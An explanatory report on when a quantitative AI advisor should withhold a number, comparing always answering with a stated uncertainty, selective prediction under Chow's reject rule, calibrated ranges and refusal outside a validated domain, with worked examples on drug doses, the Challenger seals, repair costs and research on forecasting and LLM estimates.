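# When a quantitative AI advisor should decline to give a number

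## What it means to decline a number

A quantitative AI advisor is a system that people consult for numbers, such as drug doses, load limits, cost estimates and investment returns. Today it is usually a chatbot built on a large language model. It can nearly always produce a figure, but sometimes its data, inputs or knowledge don't support one, and its builders have to decide what it should do then. Declining, or abstaining, means withholding the number the person asked for, whether or not the system gives a reason or offers other help.

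Three requests will serve as examples throughout:

- A nurse asks how much intravenous acetaminophen (paracetamol) to give a 14-year-old every six hours and leaves out the patient's weight, much like the owner who asks about a dog's prednisone in *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues.
- An engineer asks how strong a component will be at a temperature at which nobody has tested it.
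- An investor asks what a company's revenue will be in ten years.

Each of them looks like a request for a single number, and there isn't enough evidence for that number in any of them. But the reasons for this differ, and a good reply depends on the reason.

### How support can be missing

In the dose question, a published rule links weight to dose, and the advisor lacks only the patient's weight, which somebody at the bedside could read off a scale. People often leave out details like this when they type a question. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in chatbots, give the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and doesn't name a country. They cite a count by Min and colleagues, who found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries. They argue that more training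 won't remove the problem, because the gap is in the question. Training the advisor further on acetaminophen wouldn't give it this patient's weight.

No one is withholding a fact about the untested component, because the test has never taken place. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the US space shuttle, faced a similar question on 27 January 1986 about the O-rings, the seals in the boosters' joints. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings and make them seal the joint more slowly. Others on the conference call asked him to quantify his concern. "I had no data to quantify it," he later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Earlier flights didn't clearly show the effect of temperature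 either, since one at 75°F had also let soot past a seal. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off.

The same problem is milder when someone has run the test but the model doesn't have the results. A search may then be enough.

The advisor could not answer the revenue question even if it read everything the company could publish, because the customers, competitors and managers who will determine the answer haven't yet acted. Evidence about similar firms narrows the range of plausible answers, but not by much over ten years. In that time, a firm with revenue of $100 million today would reach about $134 million at 3% annual growth and about $405 million at 15%.

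Finally, a request can rest on a false premise. Suppose that the 14-year-old has severe liver disease. The FDA's label for injected acetaminophen, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised in 2021), rules the drug out for such patients. By asking how much to give, the nurse assumes that some dose is right. Multiplying the patient's weight by the usual number of milligrams per kilogram would still produce a figure, but any dose would be wrong.

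In all of these cases, the evidence doesn't support a number, and they should be distinguished from refusals on other grounds. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, groups the reasons for declining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge, or human values. The values group includes refusals meant to protect safety or privacy. For example, a chatbot whose makers have told it never to discuss drug doses will decline the nurse's question whether or not she includes the weight, so its refusal isn't a response to missing evidence.

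### Variation and ignorance

Engineers have long distinguished two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty is aleatory (from the Latin for dice) when the world itself varies, and epistemic when the observer lacks knowledge that more evidence could supply. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, illustrate both with the wind load on a building. The wind will vary however much data engineers collect. But they estimate the pattern of that variation from historical records, and a longer record gives a better estimate.

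Their worked example shows why the two are worth distinguishing. A structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Both are normally distributed, and the structure fails when load exceeds strength. The margin, strength minus load, therefore averages 30 with a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. Failure means a margin below zero, which is 2.8 standard deviations below the average, so the chance of failure is 0.27%, or about 1 in 370.

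The calculation so far covers only variation. Now suppose that the average strength comes from a handful of tests and could as easily be 45. If it is 45, the margin averages 25 and the chance of failure rises to about 1%, nearly four times as high. More tests would show which average to use, but they would not bring the chance of failure down to zero. An advisor that reports only the 0.27% accounts for the variation but hides its ignorance of the average strength.

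The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss, the textbook case of chance, could be predicted better than chance by someone who knew the coin's full physical state. It also notes that what counts as variation in one model would count as ignorance in another. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, had already drawn the distinction pragmatically, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

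Chatbots make it even harder to separate variation from ignorance, because they can ask questions. A system that must answer at once has to treat the spread of weights among 14-year-olds as variation, but a system that can ask may treat the same spread as ignorance and remove it with one question. Kirchhof and colleagues argue from cases like this that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty breaks down in conversation. They also show that researchers don't agree on what epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is. Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses left, that a seal is certain to hold or that it is certain to fail. Its ignorance is at its maximum if ignorance means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if ignorance means how many remain. If ignorance means distance from the data, it depends on how many cold seals the learner has seen. *The Origins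 of Stochasticity* (2026) likewise calls the division too crude for language models, but allows that it may be a useful foundation.

An advisor needs to work out whether any information could reduce the uncertainty before the person has to act, and who could supply it. It can do this without settling the question of labels. The nurse could supply what is missing about the dose in a minute. A laboratory could have supplied data on the seals, given time; Boisjoly had been trying to get data on their resilience since the previous October. Nobody can supply much that would reduce the uncertainty about the revenue.

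### The possible replies

An advisor has options besides giving a number or refusing. The list below orders the possible replies from most to least committal, using the dose question as an example. On the FDA label, a patient aged 13 or over who weighs at least 50 kg gets 1,000 mg every six hours. A lighter patient gets 15 mg per kilogram, up to 750 mg.

1. A point estimate, meaning a single number with no range: "1,000 mg." This is right for a patient of 50 kg or more. A patient of 40 kg should get 600 mg, so for that patient the figure is two-thirds too high.
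2. A range: "600 to 1,000 mg, with 90% confidence." This would be correct if nine in ten patients of that age weighed 40 kg or more. It is still a strange thing to hand to a nurse. The scheduled dose jumps from 750 to 1,000 mg at 50 kg, so the midpoint of the range, 800 mg, is the listed dose for nobody.
3. A bound: "Never more than 1,000 mg at a time." That holds at any weight, and it would not protect the 40 kg patient.
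4. A formula with the missing input left open: "15 mg for each kilogram if the patient weighs under 50 kg, to a maximum of 750 mg; otherwise 1,000 mg."
5. A question back: "What does the patient weigh?"
6. A refusal that says what would be needed: "A dose needs a measured weight. It also depends on whether the patient has liver disease and has taken any other acetaminophen today." (The daily maximum on the label counts every product that contains the drug.)

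An answer can be useful without committing to a number. The formula names no dose, but a nurse with a scale can do more with it than with the range. The point estimate has a different fault. Someone who reads "1,000 mg" can't tell that it assumes a patient of at least 50 kg. Kirchhof and colleagues list filling gaps with unstated assumptions among the ways a chatbot can go wrong, along with asking so many questions that the user gives up. They also note that the user may not know the missing fact. A parent at home with no scale can't answer question five, so the advisor has to fall back on the formula or the refusal.

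The best alternative to a number depends on the request. An advisor shouldn't apply a formula for a seal's strength at 53°F to a launch at 26°F without reason to trust it at that temperature. Thiokol's engineers instead recommended not launching below the coldest temperature already flown. When the investor asks for revenue in ten years, a clarifying question won't help, so the advisor has to give a wide range or decline to answer. If a request rests on a false premise, the advisor has to correct it, because a range or formula would still assume the premise was true.

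The point estimate and the range count as answers here, and the other four replies count as abstentions because they withhold the requested number. Wen and colleagues instead treat abstention as a spectrum, scored from 0 for a full answer to 1 for a full refusal, and they count even an expression of uncertainty as a form of it. Studies that define abstention differently can therefore report different rates of declining for the same set of replies. A high rate also doesn't prove that a system is unhelpful, since replies four and six are both abstentions and one of them lets the nurse finish the job.

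### Judging a range

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it. Researchers who study systems that may decline to answer often use "coverage" for the share of questions a system answers, which this report calls the answer rate. Calibration is a broader term for how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. It applies to ranges and to claims such as "80% sure that the beam will hold".

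Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage where it matters. Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 intervals at 90%, and 900 of them contain the true value, as promised. But 100 of the questions concerned untested temperatures, and the intervals contained the true value in only 60 of those, compared with 840 of the other 900. The engineer with the cold component received an interval labeled 90% that has only 60% coverage. If next year's users ask only about cold components, coverage will drop to 60% even though the system hasn't changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it now receives.

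Coverage has another weakness, which is that vagueness can buy it. An advisor who puts every company's future revenue between zero and a hundred trillion dollars will almost never miss. To compare ranges fairly, forecasters use the interval score, a formula that *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) traces back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972:

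score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside the range

Here α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allows, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1 and 2/α = 20. If the true value lies inside the range, the distance is zero and the score equals the width. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a company's revenue, in millions of dollars, turns out to be 65, and compare two 90% ranges for it. The range 40 to 60 is 20 wide and misses by 5, so it scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. The range 30 to 70 is 40 wide and contains the true value, so it scores 40. If revenue had been 55, the narrow range would have had the better (lower) score, 20 compared with 40.

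The factor of 2/α rewards forecasters for giving honest ranges. Suppose a forecaster raises the top of a 90% range by one unit. The extra width always adds 1 to the penalty, but if the truth lies beyond the new top, the change also takes 20 off. Raising the top is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of a truth above it is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the bottom. The forecaster does best by leaving a 5% chance above the range and a 5% chance below it, as an honest 90% range should. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends scores with this property when new cases no longer resemble past ones.

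The formula has two limits. It penalizes a miss above the range as much as an equal miss below it, even though an overdose of acetaminophen can destroy a liver while a slightly low dose leaves some pain. It also has no useful way to score declining. An infinitely wide range amounts to declining, and its score would be infinite, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* scores only the finite ranges and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Someone still has to decide when giving no range is better than giving a very wide one.

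### Four positions

There are four main views of what an advisor should do when support runs short:

- It should always give a number, with an honest statement of how uncertain that number is.
- It should answer only when the error it expects to make is low enough for the purpose, and decline otherwise.
- It should give a range and set the width from its errors on past cases, so that the promised coverage holds under stated conditions.
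- It should refuse any question outside the domain in which somebody has validated it, however high its stated confidence.

A single system can decline some questions and answer others with a range. For example, an advisor on component strength might decline to give a number for temperatures below the coldest tested and, above that, give ranges with widths based on past errors.

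## The case for always giving a number

Most people who ask an advisor for a number have a decision to make, such as whether to approve a component or buy shares. Proponents of always giving a number argue that these people will act on some figure whether or not the advisor supplies one, so the advisor should give its best estimate and say how uncertain that estimate is.

### Someone will have to guess

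The argument comes from the Bayesian school of statistics, which treats a probability as a measure of what a person believes, given what that person knows. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, complained about statisticians who spoke of "accepting" a hypothesis. He argued that people really decide which action to take. Morton Thiokol had to recommend launching or waiting, not decide whether the seals would hold, and waiting has consequences too.

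Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, sets out the full scheme. List the possible actions, d, and the possible values of the unknown quantity, θ. Give each pair a number u(d, θ), its utility, for how good the result would be. Then weight the utilities by how probable each value is, and take the action with the highest total:

expected utility of d = sum over all θ of u(d, θ) × p(θ)

Someone who refuses to supply p(θ) still ends up taking one of the actions, and each action makes sense only if some values of θ are likelier than others. Suppose that losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as delaying it. Anyone who recommends a delay is then acting as if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 1,000. Roger Boisjoly said that he had no data to quantify his concern, but on Lindley's account his recommendation already implied a rough number, and he could have stated it. (Whether it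 would have moved his managers is another matter.)

Lindley thinks the right action is the best one a person can think of, even if it isn't good. For example, he writes that people who refuse to vote because no candidate meets their requirements should choose the best one available, "even if awful". He had applied the same thinking to computers in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), where he argued that probability was the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty and challenged anyone to do better by another method.

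When an advisor declines to give a number, the user is left to guess and may know less than the advisor. A homeowner who asks what a new roof will cost and gets no answer will probably go by what a neighbor paid.

The argument is most convincing when the user has to act now and has nobody better to ask. But an engineer who asks a chatbot about a cold seal might know more than the chatbot does, or might know somebody who could test one. Lindley's scheme allows for this because it treats gathering information as an action, and he cites a theorem that free information can be expected to improve a decision. An advisor that follows him can therefore ask a nurse for the patient's weight before it gives a dose. Still, unlike a voter with a fixed list of candidates, someone using a chatbot can often look elsewhere, and a confident-looking figure may stop them from looking.

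### Why an honest, wide answer scores well

A forecaster who must always answer might be tempted to bluff. De Finetti had a way to remove the temptation, which Lindley describes. The forecaster states a probability x for some event and pays a penalty of (x − 1)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes that the chance is p, the penalty to expect is

p(x − 1)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

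The last term doesn't depend on x, so the forecaster does best by stating x = p, their honest belief. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Lindley notes that trainers have used this approach with weather forecasters.

The formula also gives people who know little a reason to state a number, because even a little knowledge lowers the expected penalty. Someone with no idea can say 50% and will receive a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who knows slightly more, and honestly says 70%, can expect a penalty of 0.21.

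The interval score also rewards honesty about ranges, and other proper scores do the same for whole distributions. The logarithmic score, for example, gives a larger penalty the less probability density the forecast put on the true value. Suppose a forecaster's honest uncertainty about a company's revenue is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. If the forecaster reports a standard deviation of s instead, the expected penalty, leaving out a constant, is ln s + 20²/(2s²). This is 3.5 for the honest 20, 4.4 for a report of 80, and 9.6 for a report of 5, so overconfidence by a factor of four is penalized far more than underconfidence by the same factor.

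Lindley's example of limits that are too narrow comes from physics. New measurements of the gravitational constant usually fall outside the limits that physicists gave for earlier ones. The physicists calculated their limits from the scatter among their readings and left out any bias in the apparatus. A proper scoring rule would have penalized the physicists heavily.

*Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* argues that no scoring-rule argument can prove that a forecaster must use probabilities, because its premises must already contain that conclusion in some form. Lindley dismisses the best-known alternative, a pair of upper and lower probabilities, as an unnecessary complication. An advisor that already gives probabilities can leave this dispute aside, because it needs only the narrower result that reporting its honest probabilities gives it the best expected score.

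A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe, but whether they should answer at all depends on the penalty for leaving a blank. If the penalty is 0.25, a forecaster never expects to do worse by answering. If it is 0.10, a forecaster should stay silent unless they put the chance above about 89% or below about 11%. Scoring therefore supports "always answer" only if the penalty for silence is high, and the case for a high penalty comes from the argument about unavoidable action.

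### A contractor's reserve

A very uncertain answer can still settle a decision. For example, a contractor has to set money aside for a renovation and asks an advisor what the job will cost. Every dollar left over costs the contractor 10 cents because it could have earned a return elsewhere, and every dollar short costs 30 cents because the contractor has to borrow it in a hurry. The advisor doesn't know much about the building, so it replies that any cost from $600,000 to $1,400,000 is equally likely.

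Consider raising the reserve by one dollar. If the job turns out to cost more than the reserve, the extra dollar saves 30 cents. Otherwise it wastes 10 cents. Raising the reserve is therefore worthwhile as long as

0.30 × (chance that the cost is above the reserve) > 0.10 × (chance that it is below)

The two sides are equal when the cost has a 75% chance of staying below the reserve. The contractor should therefore reserve the 75th percentile of the distribution, which is $1,200,000 here. Only the ratio of the two charges matters, so the same percentile would be right at 3 cents and 1 cent.

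With that reserve, the contractor would lose an average of $30,000 through leftover or missing money. Reserving $1,000,000, the middle of the range, raises the expected loss to $40,000. If the advisor had declined to give a number, the contractor might have reserved $800,000, the cost of the last job. The expected loss would then be $70,000, assuming the advisor's distribution is right.

If better knowledge let the advisor narrow the range to between $800,000 and $1,200,000, the best reserve would be $1,100,000 and the expected loss would fall to $15,000. But the contractor doesn't need the narrower range to decide how much to reserve today.

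The example also shows why defenders of this position want a distribution and not just a best guess. A contractor with the opposite costs, 10 cents for a shortfall and 30 for an excess, should reserve the 25th percentile, $800,000, so no single figure would suit both contractors. Lindley insists that the utilities belong to the client and that the statistician's job is to help put them into numbers.

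### What forecasters lose by being vague

All of this assumes that the advisor's probabilities carry some information. Many people doubt that, at least when the probabilities come from judgment rather than a large body of data. John Stuart Mill wrote that such estimates "are of no real value", and John Maynard Keynes held that some matters offer no basis for calculating a probability. Others object that a unique event can't have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give the usual answer, which is that every event is unique in some way, and its uniqueness depends on which other events you compare it with.

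The best evidence comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), which opens with the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

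To measure how much accuracy forecasts generally lose when they are vague, the researchers used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is de Finetti's squared penalty. They then made the forecasts vaguer by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into a few categories and moving each forecast to the middle of its category, and scored them again. Two categories correspond to saying only that something is likely or unlikely, and three correspond to low, medium and high confidence.

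The table gives the average increase in the penalty, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Number of equal categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% (22%) | 15% (10%) | 562% (142%) |
| 3 | 12% (7%) | 6% (4%) | 236% (55%) |
| 7 | 2% (1%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 40% (10%) |

The figures for superforecasters are so large partly because their original penalties are tiny. Someone who says 97% about an event that happens receives a penalty of 0.0009. Rounding to three categories changes the forecast to 83.3% and raises the penalty to 0.028, about 30 times as much. That penalty is still small, but rounding clearly makes the forecast less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be real, but that coarse scales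 discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

Ordinary forecasters lost almost nothing with seven categories, so the study supports giving a rough number much more strongly than it supports giving a fine one. It also compares precise numbers with vague ones, and an advisor that refuses gives neither. The nearest thing to a refusal is a forecaster who always says 50% and so always scores 0.25. The untrained individuals averaged 0.189, which is about a quarter better. (Part of that gap may come from knowing that dramatic events usually don't happen.)

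This finding applies to an AI advisor only within limits. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't support conclusions about forecasts several years ahead, such as the investor's question about revenue in ten years. Participants also answered different numbers of questions, and some may have skipped the ones they knew least about, which an advisor that always answers can't do.

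### What a language model's estimate is worth

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do something similar to those human forecasters. To get questions with known answers that the models were unlikely to have memorized, they computed averages for randomly chosen subgroups in three large datasets. One question, for example, asked for the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is in a certain range. The benchmark has 178 such statistics: 43 on jobs and pay from Glassdoor, 61 on company finance from PitchBook, and 74 on health from a US national survey.

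The researchers asked six models for a probability distribution over each statistic. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Each model had to choose a normal, lognormal (for quantities with a long upper tail, such as company funding) or beta (for proportions) distribution and set its parameters. The researchers told the models that the spread should reflect uncertainty about the group's average, not the variation between individuals. The models couldn't search for information. The smaller Llama was dropped from the main comparison because it kept misreading units.

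For comparison, the researchers drew five cases at random from each subgroup, such as five patients or five job postings, and estimated the average from those alone. Most models had average errors at least as large as those of the five-case estimates, and some did significantly worse. The main result was therefore that a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five samples of real data.

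The estimates from o4-mini were closer to the truth than estimates from five samples in 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the pay questions. Against 30 samples, its success rate fell to 38% on health and 9% on pay. It stayed at 51% on finance, probably because a few giant companies dominate the finance averages, and a sample of 30 can easily miss them or include too many.

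The estimates were more useful when combined with data. Updating o4-mini's distribution with the samples beat using the samples alone in 50% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the subject and the number of samples.

To see what an estimate like this is worth to a user, suppose they want the average weight of a group in which individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average of n samples has a typical error of 20/√n kg.

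- A user with no data gets the equivalent of five samples, with a typical error of about 8.9 kg. That is a rough answer, but the alternative is the user's own guess.
- A user with 50 samples already has a typical error of 2.8 kg. Adding the model's estimate is like having 55 samples, which brings the error down to 2.7 kg, a gain of about 5%.

An overconfident estimate can also hurt the second user. Suppose the model's stated uncertainty implies that its estimate is worth 100 samples. A user who believes this will give the estimate two-thirds of the weight and the real data one-third. The typical error then rises to about 6 kg, more than twice what it would have been without the model. This worry is realistic, because Renda and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the models' confidence and their accuracy, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that models' 95% intervals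 miss the truth far too often.

Newer models have since replaced all six, so the five-sample figure applies to models from 2025 and earlier. It also depends on the kind of question. Somebody had already measured every person and company behind these averages, and the models had presumably read a lot about similar ones. When nobody has tested a component at a given temperature, it's much less clear that a model's estimate is as informative as even one test.

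### What if the distribution is invented?

A system that must always answer will sometimes have no relevant information, and it can still produce a neat distribution. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) came close to observing this. They studied formulas that predict one quantity from several others, such as a house's sale price from its size and age. Each feature has a weight, and 20 examples are too few to estimate the weights well, so they asked language models for a likely value and a spread for each weight, then used the data to update these.

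When the researchers hid the names of the features, both models they tested gave likely values at or near zero. When the researchers forbade this answer, the models invented numbers in a fixed pattern that depended on the order of the features. These numbers had the direction of the effect right 52% of the time, about what chance would give, and on 20 of 26 problems they led to worse predictions than the best standard method.

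With the names visible, the model's values improved predictions on six of the 18 problems that the researchers chose by a fixed rule, by 2% to 7%. They made predictions worse on four, by 9% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four problems with worse predictions used artificial data with descriptions that didn't match how the data was generated.

The Bayesian reply has two parts. The first is that having no opinion is harder than it looks. Lindley challenges anyone to name a real quantity about which they are truly ignorant. Even the investor's company can't have revenue in ten years that is negative or larger than the world economy. De Finetti adds that a flat distribution is an opinion "just as specific" as any other. The contractor's advisor was therefore making a claim about the building when it treated all costs from $600,000 to $1,400,000 as equally likely.

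On this view, the models in Zou and Liu's experiment behaved well until the researchers interfered. An honest forecaster should give an unnamed feature a value of zero with a wide spread. Always giving a number means giving that kind of answer, and it doesn't require the forecaster to make up a direction.

Second, data can expose a bad distribution. Zou and Liu blended the model's values with a vague alternative and used the 20 examples to set how much each counted. The blend was never more than 7.5% worse than the best choice in hindsight.

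This is a good reply for users who have data, but it does much less for those who have none, to whom the model's estimate was supposed to matter most. They can check only how well the advisor has done on other questions. It's doubtful that de Finetti's defense of personal probabilities applies to a language model. He held that a probability needs no outside justification because it expresses a person's own belief, "which cannot be unknown to oneself". Zou and Liu found that the sizes and spreads a language model gave could change between responses to the same question.

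### What if users keep only the middle?

The contractor might read "$600,000 to $1,400,000", write down $1,000,000 and forget the rest. In the example this raises the expected loss by a third, from $30,000 to $40,000. Friedman and colleagues remark in a note that a single figure is the right way to sum up uncertainty about a probability, but not about a quantity. A decision about the invasion can use a 30% chance of success as it stands, but the contractor also needs to know how far the cost could be from $1,000,000.

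Defenders can answer that a refusal doesn't solve this problem, since a contractor without a range also writes down a single figure, and it may be $800,000. They can also have the advisor ask how much a shortfall would cost compared with an excess, use the answer to calculate a reserve, and lead with "Reserve $1,200,000". A contractor who remembers only one number then remembers the useful one. The contractor needn't know the ratio exactly. If they say two to one when the truth is three to one, they will reserve about $1,133,000, and the expected loss will rise only from $30,000 to about $31,000.

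This works as long as the person who asked is the one who uses the figure. If the contractor copies $1,200,000 into a budget and sends it to the building's owner, the owner may mistake it for the expected cost, which is $1,000,000.

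## The case for answering only when the expected error is low enough

A contractor with a poor estimate may be worse off than one with no estimate, who might call a surveyor instead. Supporters of selective prediction want the advisor to take this risk into account. A selective predictor combines a model that produces answers with a rule for which ones to give. The rule compares the expected harm of answering with the expected harm of declining.

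### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in papers of 1957 and 1970, starting from machines that read characters. Such a machine can name a letter or reject it and leave it for a person to read. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs d. If the machine's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p, while declining costs d for certain. The machine should therefore answer when

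1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d

The relative costs of error and rejection determine how sure an advisor should be before it answers (Hellman and Raviv, 1970, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*). Let d be the cost of declining divided by the cost of a wrong answer. The advisor should answer only when its probability of error is no higher than d. Suppose a homeowner asks which of two pumps will fit a well. If the advisor declines, the homeowner needs a plumber's visit, which costs $200, while replacing a wrong pump costs $1,000. Here d is 0.2, so the advisor should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. If the wrong pump would also flood the basement and bring the cost to $20,000, d falls to 0.01 and the advisor should be at least 99% sure.

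To apply the rule, the advisor only has to know whether the true probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

### Rules for numbers

An estimate of a quantity is almost never exactly right, so a rule for numbers has to consider how far off the estimate is likely to be. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derive one for squared error. Let μ be the average of the values that are possible given what the advisor knows, and σ² their variance. If the advisor answers a, the expected squared error is

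(a − μ)² + σ²

The advisor can remove the first term by answering μ, but no answer reduces the second term, σ². It should therefore answer μ when σ² is at most the penalty for declining, and decline otherwise.

The penalty for declining is in squared units, so its square root is easier to think about. Suppose an engineer prefers no estimate of a structure's strength to one that is typically off by more than 5 units. The penalty is then 25, and the advisor should answer when the standard deviation is 5 or less. It would decline in the earlier example, where the structure's strength had a standard deviation of 10.

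The same rule gave de Finetti's forecaster thresholds of about 89% and 11% when the penalty for not answering was 0.10, because an event with probability p, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p).

Finding σ² is difficult. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) notes that numerical predictors have no obvious confidence score unless they output probabilities, so the variance has to be estimated. Denis and colleagues estimate it by training one model to predict the quantity and a second to predict the first model's squared errors. The second model needs past errors on similar cases to learn from, and there were none for a seal at 26°F.

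Setting a tolerance is simpler. Suppose a contractor can use a cost estimate only if it is within 10% of the final bill. Every estimate is then either right or wrong, so Chow's original rule applies. If the errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5% of the bill, about 95% of estimates will be right. If the standard deviation is 8%, about 79% will be. At d = 0.2, the advisor should answer in the first case and decline in the second, where the chance of error is about 21%, just above d.

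The drawback is that an estimate 11% off counts the same as one 300% off. That may be acceptable for a budget with a 10% contingency fund, but it's a poor way to judge drug doses.

### Ten estimates in order of confidence

Suppose two advisors have estimated the cost of the same ten repairs, and the bills have arrived. Their estimates were identical, but they differed in which ones they were most sure of. The table lists the estimates from the first advisor's most confident to its least. Each error rate is the share of answers that would have fallen outside the 10% tolerance if the advisor had given only that many of its most confident estimates and declined the rest.

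| Answers given | Estimate | Final bill | Within 10%? | Error rate, first advisor | Error rate, second advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,100 | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | $5,000 | $4,800 | Yes | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | $900 | $950 | Yes | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | $12,000 | $12,500 | Yes | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | $7,000 | $9,000 | No | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | $3,000 | $3,200 | Yes | 17% | 33% |
| 7 | $15,000 | $14,000 | Yes | 14% | 43% |
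| 8 | $4,000 | $5,500 | No | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | $20,000 | $21,500 | Yes | 22% | 33% |
| 10 | $8,000 | $14,000 | No | 30% | 30% |

The second advisor ranked its three bad estimates first, fourth and seventh. Both advisors are wrong 30% of the time if they answer everything. The first can cut its error rate to 14% by answering only seven questions, or to zero by answering only four. The second never gets below 30%, however many questions it declines.

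With d = 0.2, the first advisor does best by answering four questions. The six it declines add 1.2 to its loss, whereas answering all ten would give a loss of 3. With d = 0.4, it should answer seven, for a total loss of 2.2. The second advisor gains nothing by answering only some of the questions. It should decline all ten at d = 0.2 and answer all ten at d = 0.4. An advisor's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it will benefit from being able to decline some questions.

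### What a guarantee covers

The first advisor made no mistakes in its four most confident answers. Could an advisor promise never to make a mistake when it answers?

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, showed that under strong conditions an advisor can be certain that every answer it gives is right, provided it can decline some questions. Suppose a component always fails below some whole number of degrees and always holds at or above it. In tests it held at 60°F and failed at 30°F, so the turning point could be anywhere from 31°F to 60°F. The advisor can answer "holds" at 60°F or above and "fails" at 30°F or below, because every possible turning point gives the same answer there and one of them must be the true one. It must decline in between. No other strategy with the same certainty can answer more often. If the tests come from the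 same source as the later questions, the share of questions the advisor declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests.

The proof requires that the inputs fully determine the outcome and that the true rule is among those considered. The shuttle's seals did not fit these conditions neatly, since one had let soot past at 75°F. The guarantee also becomes much weaker with infinitely many candidate rules. Even when each rule is just a straight line between two categories, El-Yaniv and Wiener found distributions of cases for which an advisor that must never be wrong has to decline everything.

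*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a way to keep an image classifier's error rate below a chosen target, with high probability, by answering only when its confidence score is above a cutoff. The method needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and a sample of labeled images. The user chooses the target error rate and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. For each cutoff it tries, the method counts the errors among the images that score above it and uses that count to calculate a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is below the target, the method tries a looser cutoff; otherwise it tries a stricter one. A sample of m images takes about log₂ m tries, and the method divides δ among them so that the overall chance of a misleading result stays below δ.

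On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered for every image. With a target error rate of 1% and an allowed 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding it, the method answered for 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those it answered. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the method could meet a 2% target only by declining 79% of the images.

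The upper limit is easiest to see when there are no errors. If the user fixes the cutoff in advance and all n answers above it are right, the limit b at 95% confidence solves

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05

For four answers, b is 53%, so the first advisor's perfect record on four repairs supports only the claim that it is wrong less than 53% of the time. The advisor would need 59 right answers in a row to support an error rate below 5%, and 299 to support one below 1%.

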